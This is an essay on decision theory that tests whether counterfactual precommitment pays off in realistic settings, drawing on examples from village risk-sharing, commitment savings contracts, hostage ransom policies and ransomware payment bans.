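A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed a closer match. A company prints 100 lottery tickets, sells them for $100 each, and pays $10,000 for the winning one. When only two tickets are left and nobody has won, the company's van comes to your house. You are out, so your neighbour, who is also your best friend, buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for his $100 back.

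The ticket had an even chance of winning, so buying it was worth $4,900 to you on average, almost as much as the $4,950 average in Omega's game. Two readers said they would repay your neighbour for the losing ticket. Others replied that friendship explains their willingness to pay, since the $100 is an investment in the relationship and encourages him to do you similar favours. Another pointed out that the two outcomes aren't linked as they are in Omega's game, because your neighbour might have handed over the winnings whether or not you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

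We can add the link by supposing that he buys the ticket only if he expects you to repay him, so his judgement of you replaces Omega's prediction. Suppose he judges repayers and non-repayers correctly with the same probability *a*, and that even non-repayers would give him $100 out of a win. Repayers then average 4,900*a* dollars and non-repayers average 4,950(1 − *a*), so repayers do better if *a* is above about 50.3%, which a best friend can surely manage.

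This version does have the form of the mugging, because once the ticket has lost, repaying him brings you nothing from the ticket. But he spent $100 on your behalf, whereas Omega spends nothing when the coin lands tails, so fairness is a reason to repay him even if he never thought about what you would do. Removing fairness, friendship and future favours would require a stranger who lost nothing on the ticket and is leaving the country tonight, and that example isn't much more realistic than Omega.

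### Hiding a low card

In the card game between Alice and Bob, Alice loses *p*² dollars when Bob gives probability *p* to her card being high. She can prove that a card is low by showing it. Suppose she shows a fraction *s* of her low cards, and Bob knows this. When she keeps a card hidden, he gives probability 1/(2 − *s*) to its being high. Her average loss is then

1 / [2(2 − *s*)]

dollars. She loses 25 cents a game if she never shows a low card, 33 cents if she shows half of them and 50 cents if she shows them all.

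Bob's skill at reasoning about Alice takes the place of Omega's skill at reasoning about the player. LessWrong's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* reports that Scott Garrabrant, who devised the game, prefers it to the original because the original feels like a trick. In his game, Alice creates the problem herself by wanting to keep a secret.

Hiding low cards is better for Alice only if Bob is good at predicting her, though. Suppose he guesses whether she always shows low cards or never does, is right with probability *a*, and then answers as if he were certain. On average, Alice loses (1 + 3*a*)/8 dollars if she shows low cards and 1 − 3*a*/4 dollars if she hides them, so hiding is better only if *a* is above 7/9, or about 78%. If Bob is right 70% of the time, hiding low cards costs Alice almost 9 cents a game more than showing them.

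An updateless Alice who knew this would show her low cards. If she wrongly believed that Bob could read her perfectly, she would hide them and lose money on average across all games, including those in which she drew a high card. This systematic loss is small but realistic, and like Fred's mistake about the dog walks, it comes from overrating a predictor.

The everyday equivalent is a press office that answers "no comment" to every rumour, true or false, so that journalists can't infer anything from the answer. The office will face more rumours, and journalists know its record, so repetition and reputation are enough to explain the policy. A single game against a stranger involves neither, but 78% accuracy is also hard to believe in such a game.

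### Refusing to haze

Another proposed counterpart is a club whose members decide each year whether to haze the newcomers. Everyone wants most of all to avoid being hazed, but those who have been hazed would rather haze the next group than let them off. For them, refusing to haze means giving up something they want, and it can't undo their own hazing.

In hazing, nobody predicts whether you will haze the next group. Your policy of refusing could have spared you only if the older members reasoned much as you do, so that they would tend to refuse if you would. The fact that they hazed you suggests that they reason differently. If so, a policy of refusing gains you nothing even on average, and an updateless agent who knew this in advance would see no selfish reason to refuse. People who break the chain probably do so because they feel sorry for the next group.

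### How well must a driver read a face?

Situations like Parfit's Hitchhiker are easier to find in real life. They don't support paying Omega, but they show how accurately people need to judge one another for honest dealing to be profitable.

Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* describes the driver as "very good at reading faces", but with the usual life-or-death stakes she only needs to be slightly better than chance. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000, and she judges payers and cheats equally well, payers do better as soon as she is right more than 50.025% of the time. If a ride is worth *V* dollars to you and costs *c*, her accuracy has to be above *V*/(2*V* − *c*). For a ride worth $50 with $20 for petrol, that is 62.5%. If the ride is worth only $25, it is about 83%, so she needs to be much more accurate when the ride is worth little more than you pay for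 it.

The essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm* argues that people constantly use this skill. We form impressions of strangers almost at once, read expressions that others can't fully control, and seldom hire or move in with people without getting to know them first. The essay acknowledges that con men often seem trustworthy and that shy, honest people often don't. It gives no accuracy figures, but argues that CDT can go wrong whenever other people's impressions of you are at all related to what you will do.

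One of its examples is a job interview. A candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000. A candidate who comes across as shy gets nothing, and if they then act boldly, they also get laughed at, which costs them $10. Acting timidly therefore looks like the safer choice once the interview has begun. But people who know they will act timidly come across as shy from the start, so they don't get the job.

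That last step matters more than the correlation. If interviewers respond to nervousness caused by planning to be timid, you gain by changing the plan. But if they respond to a naturally confident face, you may gain nothing by becoming bold, even if bold people do better on average. The same is true of the driver, who will pick up a cheat who looks honest and may refuse an honest person who looks shifty.

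### Does reading a face count as prediction for FDT?

Readers of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued about whether FDT recommends paying a human driver. The post says that drivers can get some information about you, since people constantly reveal the rules they live by, sometimes by writing long blog posts saying they wouldn't pay. A commenter replied that FDT requires far more than some correlation, and that a driver looking at your face isn't running your decision procedure.

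Another reader suggested that a human driver may be a poor judge of an ideal FDT agent but a fairly good judge of a human trying to follow FDT. The first commenter answered that the driver is reading your *belief* about what you will do, so an FDT agent would spend $50 to make itself temporarily and falsely believe that it will pay $100. The same commenter was later less sure, and thought FDT might recommend paying the $100 if your belief is a consequence of your decision procedure's output.

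Which side is right depends on how the hitchhiker forms his belief about whether he will pay. If he knows himself well, he works out whether he would pay, and his face shows what he concluded. If he were going to decide differently, he would believe something different and look different, so the driver's judgement depends on his decision even though she never reasons as he does. If he is good at fooling himself, he can sincerely promise to pay and then leave without paying, so the dependence is much weaker. An updateless agent needs to know how often the driver would rescue it if its policy were to pay, and how often if its policy were to cheat, but it doesn't need to decide whether she counts as a predictor.

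Even if many hitchhikers paid, that wouldn't show that people reason like this. *Newcomblike problems are the norm* attributes much of our success in such situations to reputation and to a sense of honour and fairness, which make cheating less attractive. In a comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, someone with a background in economics makes a similar point about voting. One vote hardly matters, but people enjoy doing something public-spirited and looking good to others, and ordinary economic models can include both motives.

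### Loans that depend on luck

Village insurance looks more like the insurer's visit in December, because money changes hands after everyone knows who was lucky. In many poor farming communities, households with a good harvest help those with a bad one, though no court would make them. The lucky household gets nothing in return for that season's help, but it would have received help if its own harvest had failed.

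Udry (1990) surveyed four villages in northern Nigeria and found that loans there served partly as insurance. Lenders didn't ask for collateral, because villagers already knew a good deal about one another's affairs. What a borrower owed depended on how both parties had fared since the loan. In an invented example, someone who borrowed $100 might repay $80 if his own crop failed and $120 if the lender's did.

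*Risk and Insurance in a Rural Credit Market* (Udry, 1994) uses two models of these loans. One assumes everybody keeps to the contract, and the other allows for default and imperfect information. Estimates of both models show that a substantial part of the repayments depended on luck, but that villagers didn't share risk as fully as they could have.

A borrower who repays $120 to an unlucky lender is a little like someone who pays Omega. He pays the extra $20 under an arrangement that would have helped him if his own crop had failed. But even an updateful borrower has plenty of reasons to pay, because he has already used the lender's money, he accepted the terms before either knew how the harvest would turn out, and his neighbours will hear if he defaults.

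### What keeps the lucky paying

Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, built a model of such arrangements and tested it on three villages in southern India. In the model, a lucky household helps others only if

value of future insurance + penalty for refusing ≥ cost of helping now.

A household that refuses loses its insurance from then on. It may also face social penalties, such as a reprimand from the village council.

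For example, suppose two households are equally likely to be the lucky one each season. The lucky household gives up $100, which is worth $150 to the unlucky one because it needs the money more. Each household then expects to gain 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25 a season. If a household values each season at 95% of the one before, all its future seasons of insurance are worth $475 today, so it pays the $100 when it is lucky. If it values each season at only 70% of the one before, they are worth about $58, and it pays only if refusing would also bring a penalty worth at least $42.

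The household pays for insurance it may need later, as CDT would recommend. This calculation doesn't involve the branch that didn't occur. In its final season, with no penalty, the household would keep the $100.

Ligon and colleagues used six years of data on 106 households from a survey that ran from 1975 to 1984. They compared changes in each household's share of village income with changes in its share of village consumption. If households shared nothing, the two would move together, and if they shared all their risks, consumption wouldn't respond to a household's own luck. Consumption shares moved 28% as much as income shares in the village of Aurepalle, 12% in Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. Lucky households were therefore giving up much of their good fortune, or protecting themselves in some other way.

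When Ligon and colleagues fitted the model to these changes, it predicted responses of about 12.5% in Aurepalle and Shirapur and 13% in Kanzara. They describe this as in line with the data, which is fair for Shirapur and Kanzara, but the prediction for Aurepalle is less than half the actual response. The fitted penalties were close to zero, so in this version of the model people pay almost entirely to keep their future insurance.

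Fitting the model to the level of each household's consumption instead gives large penalties, equivalent to losing between 12% and 21% of consumption in every period. This version better explains which households consume more, but predicts that their consumption hardly responds to their own luck. Since neither version fits everything, we can't tell from the data how much households pay for the sake of future insurance and how much they pay out of fear of the neighbours. The model also leaves out saving, although recorded income was well above consumption in most years.

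Altruism may matter too. Ligon and colleagues report that Foster and Rosenzweig found that altruism helped sustain transfers in India and Pakistan, while Lund and Fafchamps found little sign of it among rice farmers in the Philippines, who mostly relied on friends and family. People may also use formal contracts where they are available. *Formal and Informal Risk Sharing in LDCs* (Dubois, Jullien and Magnac, 2008) models households that insure one another through both formal contracts and informal agreements.

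We would expect the villagers to have shared their risks more fully if they had known one another's incomes and had all acted as they would have bound themselves to act before the harvest. So their behaviour doesn't look like thorough counterfactual precommitment, but it also doesn't show that a precommitter would lose money there. Someone who helped every unlucky neighbour and got no help in return would lose $50 a season in the example above, but a sensible policy would be to help only neighbours with a record of helping others.

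### Savings contracts that backfired

The villagers had informal agreements, but people can also bind themselves formally. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) randomly chose half of a sample of 913 people from low-income areas to be offered a savings account at a Philippine bank that committed them to regular deposits. Each client chose a savings plan and a penalty that would go to charity if they failed to keep to it. The bank closed the account and charged the penalty if a client fell three or more deposits behind, according to a blog post with the same title that John wrote under an earlier name, Hofmann.

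Of the people who received the offer, 27% opened an account, and 55% of those defaulted. The defaulters paid a penalty of between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the client opened the account, so most defaulters had hardly saved anything. John thinks this pattern suggests that people chose the wrong contract, rather than that they had bad luck. One likely explanation is that they set the penalty too low to change their behaviour. People who were more aware of their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, and those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

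After subtracting penalties, the offer still raised savings by an average of 429 pesos per person, counting those who turned it down. The pesos were the clients' own, so this wasn't a profit. The account paid 1.5% interest in a year when prices rose by 3.1%, so the contract offered little financial return for the risk of a penalty. Its benefit was helping people save for things like school fees without borrowing from moneylenders.

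Failed commitments are common elsewhere too. John reports that 66% of smokers who staked their savings on quitting failed the test and lost 277 pesos on average. Among people who bet on their own weight loss, 80% lost the bet, with an average stake of $143. But 63% of people who pledged to keep going to the gym succeeded.

These losses come from actual precommitment. A counterfactual precommitter signs nothing, and so pays no penalty for failing to follow through. But the results raise doubt about whether people could follow an imagined commitment. Many of John's clients broke a plan they had chosen themselves, with their own money at stake. It seems optimistic to expect people to keep a plan they never made, for a benefit they know they won't receive.

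### An experiment that would come closer

None of these studies isolates a one-off request whose only benefit would have come in an outcome that didn't occur. Udry's borrowers had received a loan, the Indian households expected more harvests, and John's clients had signed a contract. A household that has a good harvest just before leaving its village forever would be a better test, especially if it has no relatives there. But even if that household helped its neighbours before leaving, we wouldn't know whether the neighbours would have helped it only because they expected it to help them.

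A laboratory could get closer with small stakes and a human Omega:

1. Participants earn $20 for a dull task. A week later, a randomly chosen half of them take a short course on the case for counterfactual precommitment, and the rest take a course on something else. Nobody mentions a game.
2. Each participant talks for ten minutes to a stranger, who knows the rules of the game but not which course the participant took. The stranger predicts whether the participant would pay on tails, and earns a bonus for being right.
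3. A computer tosses a fair coin. Only then do participants learn the rules, the result, and how accurate the strangers have been.
4. On heads, participants receive $100 if the stranger predicted that they would pay. On tails, the computer asks them for $10. It records their answers under code numbers, so nobody can find out who paid, and the money goes back into the research budget.
5. A separate group gets the same request for $10 on tails, but learns that nothing would have happened on heads.

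The strangers make their predictions before a random toss, so the experimenter can use the tails group to estimate how often the strangers expect payment from payers and from refusers. This works even though nobody sees what the heads group would have done on tails. With these stakes, payers earn more on average than refusers if the strangers' rate of expecting payment is more than ten percentage points higher for payers.

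That comparison could still mislead, because payers may have more honest-looking faces. The courses help because they change how people decide without changing their faces. Suppose the course on precommitment raises the share of payers from 20% to 60%, which costs the people who took it an average of $2 each. They recover that loss if the strangers predict that at least four more in every hundred of them will pay. If the strangers notice no difference, the course lowers their average earnings, even counting those who got heads.

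Such a result would be the most realistic systematic loss yet, though an updateless agent who knew that strangers couldn't see the difference would have kept its $10. If the true rise were eight in a hundred, the experimenter would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to distinguish it reliably from the break-even rise of four in a hundred.

The separate group shows how many people hand over $10 just because somebody asked. If people in this group pay as often as everyone else, there is no sign that the lost $100 influenced anyone. Pride would be harder to rule out, because some people may enjoy keeping their side of such a bargain enough to pay $10 for it, even in private.

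## Refusing threats and ransoms

Defenders of counterfactual precommitment often use refusing threats as their realistic example, because people, companies and governments do receive threats, while nobody is likely to meet Omega. Once somebody has made a threat and will carry it out, refusing usually leaves the victim worse off than giving in. A policy of refusing helps only when the expectation of getting nothing deters someone from making a threat. Paying Omega $100 is similar, because the person who pays loses money in the situation that occurs and would have benefited only in one that didn't.

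### Counterfactual blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein give a clear example. An artificial agent has become rich trading stocks. An honest researcher obtains its source code and can predict perfectly what it would do. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only if quite sure the agent will pay.

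Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so an updateful agent pays. The researcher can see this in the agent's code, and so releases the virus and collects the money. An updateless agent compares whole policies. Agents that pay lose $100 million, while agents that refuse lose nothing because the researcher leaves them alone. The updateless agent therefore adopts a policy of refusing even if it sees the virus running.

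If the researcher predicts perfectly, refusing is easier to accept than paying Omega, because a refuser never gets the demand and so never bears the cost. If the researcher sometimes makes mistakes, the two cases become alike, because a refuser who gets the demand anyway has to lose an extra $50 million for the sake of situations in which no demand arrived.

Soares and Fallenstein add a version called retro blackmail, in which the researcher steals the agent's original code and the agent can rewrite itself afterwards. A CDT agent won't rewrite itself to refuse. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the stolen code, which it can no longer change, so refusing would only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Choosing by policy isn't enough to solve this, because the agent also has to treat its choice as determining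 what the researcher's copy of it does, as FDT would.

Some refusals don't require any precommitment. In a third case, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows the truth asks it for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. Agents that pay lose an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for agents that refuse. But a CDT agent also refuses, since paying can't undo a scandal, so the case isn't evidence for or against acting on commitments one never made.

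### How many threats refusal must prevent

Suppose paying costs *R* each time and refusing costs *L*. People who would pay receive *t*₁ threats a year, and people who would refuse receive *t*₂. Payers then lose *t*₁*R* a year and refusers lose *t*₂*L*, so refusing is the better policy only if

*t*₂ / *t*₁ < *R* / *L*

If refusing a threat costs ten times as much as paying, a policy of refusing saves money only if it prevents more than 90% of the threats a payer would receive.

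| Cost of refusing, compared with paying | Share of threats that refusal must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (counterfactual blackmail) | More than 33% |
| 2 times | More than 50% |
| 10 times | More than 90% |
| 100 times | More than 99% |

If refusing costs less than paying, the decision theories agree that anyone should refuse. So refusal only tests counterfactual precommitment when *L* is larger than *R*. The larger the gap, the better the person making threats has to be at telling refusers from payers for precommitment to save money.

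*R* and *L* should both be averages, since some people don't carry out their threats and others carry them out even after being paid. *R* can also grow, because someone who has paid once may face a bigger demand next time. An updateless agent that knew these numbers would refuse some threats and give in to others. Schwarz's complaint that FDT refuses to pay a reliable blackmailer even $1 applies only where refusal would have prevented nearly all such threats.

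### A threat made by mistake

In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, the philosopher Richard Chappell adapts a story from Derek Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe does so, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. The next day Tom sees that Joe has changed and leaves him alone. Later, Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores him, and they both die.

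A break-even calculation shows how risky Joe's policy was. Suppose each shoeshine is a $10 nuisance to Joe and his death is a $1,000,000 loss. If Tom would otherwise have made Joe shine his shoes every day for ten years, the pill saves Joe $36,500. It is worth taking only if the chance of a fatal glitch in those ten years is below 3.65%. If Tom is less stable than that, Joe should keep shining shoes, unless Tom's demands are likely to grow.

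A commenter suggests that a better disposition is to ignore all threats except those that obviously come from a glitch. That helps if nobody can fake a glitch. Otherwise Tom has a reason to act confused, just as a sensible driver in Chicken has a reason to seem crazy. Another commenter thinks Joe didn't really make his last choice, because the pill had already determined it. That is true of Chappell's Joe, who actually took the pill. But a counterfactual precommitter would have to ignore the threat without having taken the pill, because he would once have wanted to take it.

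### Gauthier and Parfit on profitable dispositions

The story comes from a long argument about whether it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) imagines that you and I are farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. My crops are ready next week and yours a week later, and you will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to retire to Florida. If I judge each act by its consequences from that moment on, I am like Parfit's hitchhiker and can't sincerely promise to repay you, so we both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that I have misunderstood my reasons. Giving a sincere assurance and then honouring it is the best course I can choose, so I have good reason to honour it.

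Parfit thinks this runs together two questions. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001), he tells the original version of Joe's story, set on a desert island. I have made myself ignore threats, and in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Parfit asks whether it can be rational for me to refuse, and considers three versions of Gauthier's view. They differ on Omega and the hitchhiker too:

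| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | Refuse the coconut? | Pay the driver? | Pay Omega after tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| you had good reason to expect it to benefit you when you acquired it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| you have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better | No | Yes | No |
| you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better | No | No | No |

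According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted the top version, including its advice to die rather than hand over a coconut, but later moved to the middle one. This change significantly weakens his argument as a defense of paying Omega, because being a payer has brought no benefit after tails, whereas it has after a rescue.

Parfit doesn't accept the middle version either. Suppose my habit of ignoring threats once saved my life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The habit has still been good for me on balance, so by the middle version I should keep the coconut and die. Parfit sees no reason to keep acting on a disposition that has become disastrous.

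Another of his examples separates the disposition from the acts more sharply. A robber says he will start killing my children unless I open my safe. I take a drug that makes me temporarily insane, and the robber sees this and realises that threatening me is pointless. While drugged, I burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational even though it led me to burn the manuscripts, which was irrational. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) concludes more generally that merely having a disposition may bring benefits while the acts it produces do only harm.

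The drug is a poor model of refusing a blackmailer, though. The robber responds to my insanity and would leave even if I happened to burn nothing, but the blackmailer responds to what I would do when threatened, so I can't reliably get the benefit of refusing if I would actually give in. Parfit would answer that refusing is still not rational, because being unable to act otherwise doesn't justify an act. He may be right about the word "rational". But he grants that ignoring threats can be better for people on the whole, so he hasn't shown that they lose money by it.

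### Do ransoms lead to more kidnappings?

Kidnapping is the best-studied real case. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) analysed kidnappings by terrorists between 1978 and 2013. They modelled kidnappings as random events whose underlying rate can jump at certain dates, and estimated how that rate responds when kidnappers get what they demand. They compared the United States and Britain, which say they refuse to make concessions, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries known for making them, such as France, Germany and Italy. The last two groups overlap heavily.

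They found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler sums this up as "trading one for one", meaning each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more abduction.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, is more doubtful, finding little evidence that refusal deters kidnappers but somewhat better evidence that concessions encourage them. Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, reviewed old case studies, newer research and a database of kidnappings. The database lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016, only about eight a year, which makes trends hard to detect. Americans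 were kidnapped most often, followed by the British with 149, the French with 143 and the Germans with 108.

In one of his examples, Brazil's government freed 15 prisoners in 1969 in exchange for the American ambassador. The following year, kidnappers won the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make such exchanges. Argentina's government refused too, and guerrillas turned to companies, which paid ransoms that rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Refusal there may have protected officials, but it may also have led kidnappers to target executives instead.

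New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates from 2001 to 2016. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. *Held Hostage*, a study by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center of Westerners kidnapped from 2001 to 2015, is consistent with this. Jenkins reports that it found kidnappers often seized whoever was within reach, and that nationality mainly affected what happened to hostages after capture.

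These findings conflict less than they seem to. A count of victims by nationality doesn't adjust for how many Americans or French people the kidnappers could reach. And if kidnappers seize any Westerner they can find, a French ransom will encourage them to take Americans too. Ransoms could then cause many kidnappings without producing any difference in kidnapping rates between countries. Refusing to pay would help protect everybody, but the harm would fall on the refuser's own hostages.

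### Did refusal prevent enough of them?

The harm to hostages is large. According to New America, jihadist groups released 81% of hostages from the European Union, not counting Britain, but only 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. The West Point researchers found that such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages.

To apply the break-even to these figures, we can ignore the money and count only the hostages who didn't come home, which was 19% of those taken when countries paid and 75% when they refused. Refusal would therefore have to prevent about 75% of kidnappings to make a country's citizens safer. If Brandt and colleagues are right that concessions lead to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, refusal prevents only between 39% and 47% of them, which is not enough.

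This rough calculation may understate the case for refusal. Jihadists particularly hate the United States, and might have killed many Americans even if Washington had paid. On the estimate most favourable to refusal, the policy would break even if at least 40% of American hostages would have failed to come home anyway. But hostility can't easily explain the whole gap, since the West Point researchers note that jihadists view France similarly and still release far more of its citizens.

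After a failed rescue in 2010, the French government resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, though it didn't stop paying altogether. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after that failed rescue. Some of those hostages died in rescues or in reprisals for them, so refusing to pay wasn't the only cause.

The calculation also leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins notes that Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentina's could get that much from a single kidnapping. A government that refuses to pay in order to keep money from terrorists is deciding by what the payment would cause, as CDT recommends.

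### Governments that refuse in public and pay in private

The United States adopted its policy almost by accident. In 1973, terrorists holding two American diplomats in Khartoum demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a reporter that the government would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the terrorists killed both Americans and a Belgian official.

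Later governments didn't always keep to this. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and kidnappers took more people while it was doing so. Other governments, employers and families also paid for Americans. According to the figures Jenkins gives from Brandt and colleagues, kidnappers won concessions in the following shares of cases:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
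|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers did slightly better with Americans than with citizens of the countries known for giving in. Afterwards, they still won concessions in about one in ten cases involving Americans, compared with about one in four involving citizens of those countries. Nobody has observed a country that always refuses, and such a country might deter more kidnappers than these figures imply.

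Data like these can show whether kidnappings tend to rise after concessions, and how hostages from different countries fare. It is harder to tell whether concessions cause the kidnappings, because a group that wants money will both take more hostages and accept more ransoms. Hidden payments make refusing countries look more consistent than they are. The threats that refusal prevented don't appear in any database, so researchers have to infer them from a model.

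Kidnappers may also take little notice of announcements. Jenkins suggests that they may not know American policy, may not believe it, or may not care, because they want publicity or a shield against bombing. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings, and he thinks most of them were criminals who wanted cash and didn't mind whether a family or a government paid. Kidnappers also know about the ransoms they receive in secret, so a country's record is more likely to deter them than its announcements, if anything does.

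### Bans on ransomware payments

Criminals who use ransomware lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. Several governments have tried to remove the option of paying. Information Security Buzz reports that North Carolina bars public bodies from paying attackers, that Florida has a similar law with exceptions, and that New York has proposed a ban that would also cover private companies. Britain announced restrictions on payments by public bodies in July 2025. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, a North Carolina official says the law takes the decision "off the table", which makes it actual precommitment.

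In 2022 StateScoop described the North Carolina and Florida laws as untested. A test would compare attacks on public bodies in those states with attacks in similar states, before and after each law. A ban could still fail to deter attacks simply because attackers didn't know which state a computer was in.

IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* reports a warning from a task force of security experts that an American ban would do more harm than good for now, because most organisations can't recover quickly from an attack. For a hospital without backups, *L* might be 50 times *R*, so a ban would have to prevent 98% of attacks to break even. With good backups, *L* might be only twice *R*, and preventing half would be enough. StateScoop reports a hope that bans will push organisations to make backups. If so, a ban could pay off partly by reducing *L*, which wouldn't require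 attackers to predict anything.

### Refusers who never announced it

Nixon's statement and the ransomware laws are public commitments. The kidnapping studies cover governments that have declared a policy, built up a record, or both. A government with a record has an ordinary reason to refuse, since giving in would invite more threats. None of this evidence shows what happens to someone who has never announced a policy, has no record, and refuses only because they would have wanted to commit to refusing beforehand.

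The finding that kidnappers often seize whoever is available is bad news for such a person. If kidnappers can't tell silent refusers from payers, *t*₂ equals *t*₁, and refusers lose *L* − *R* more than payers in each kidnapping. An updateless agent that knew this would pay, at least if it cared only about itself. One that overestimated how well kidnappers can recognize refusers would refuse and systematically lose, much as Fred does when he overestimates Alice.

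A defender could reply that other potential victims reason the same way, so if you refuse, they will too. Suppose kidnappings fall in proportion to the share of people who would refuse. If refusing is ten times as bad for a victim as paying, more than nine tenths of potential victims would have to decide as you do for the policy to leave each of them better off. Few people reason this way, so the reply doesn't help much.

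Silent refusal is more likely to save money against a blackmailer who studies each target first. Suppose a blackmailer reads people's stolen emails, then demands $1,000 to keep quiet about something that would cost the victim $5,000. He predicts fairly well who will pay, threatening 60% of those who would pay and 15% of those who would refuse. Even so, payers lose an average of $600 and refusers lose an average of $750. Refusers lose less than payers only if he threatens fewer than 12% of them.
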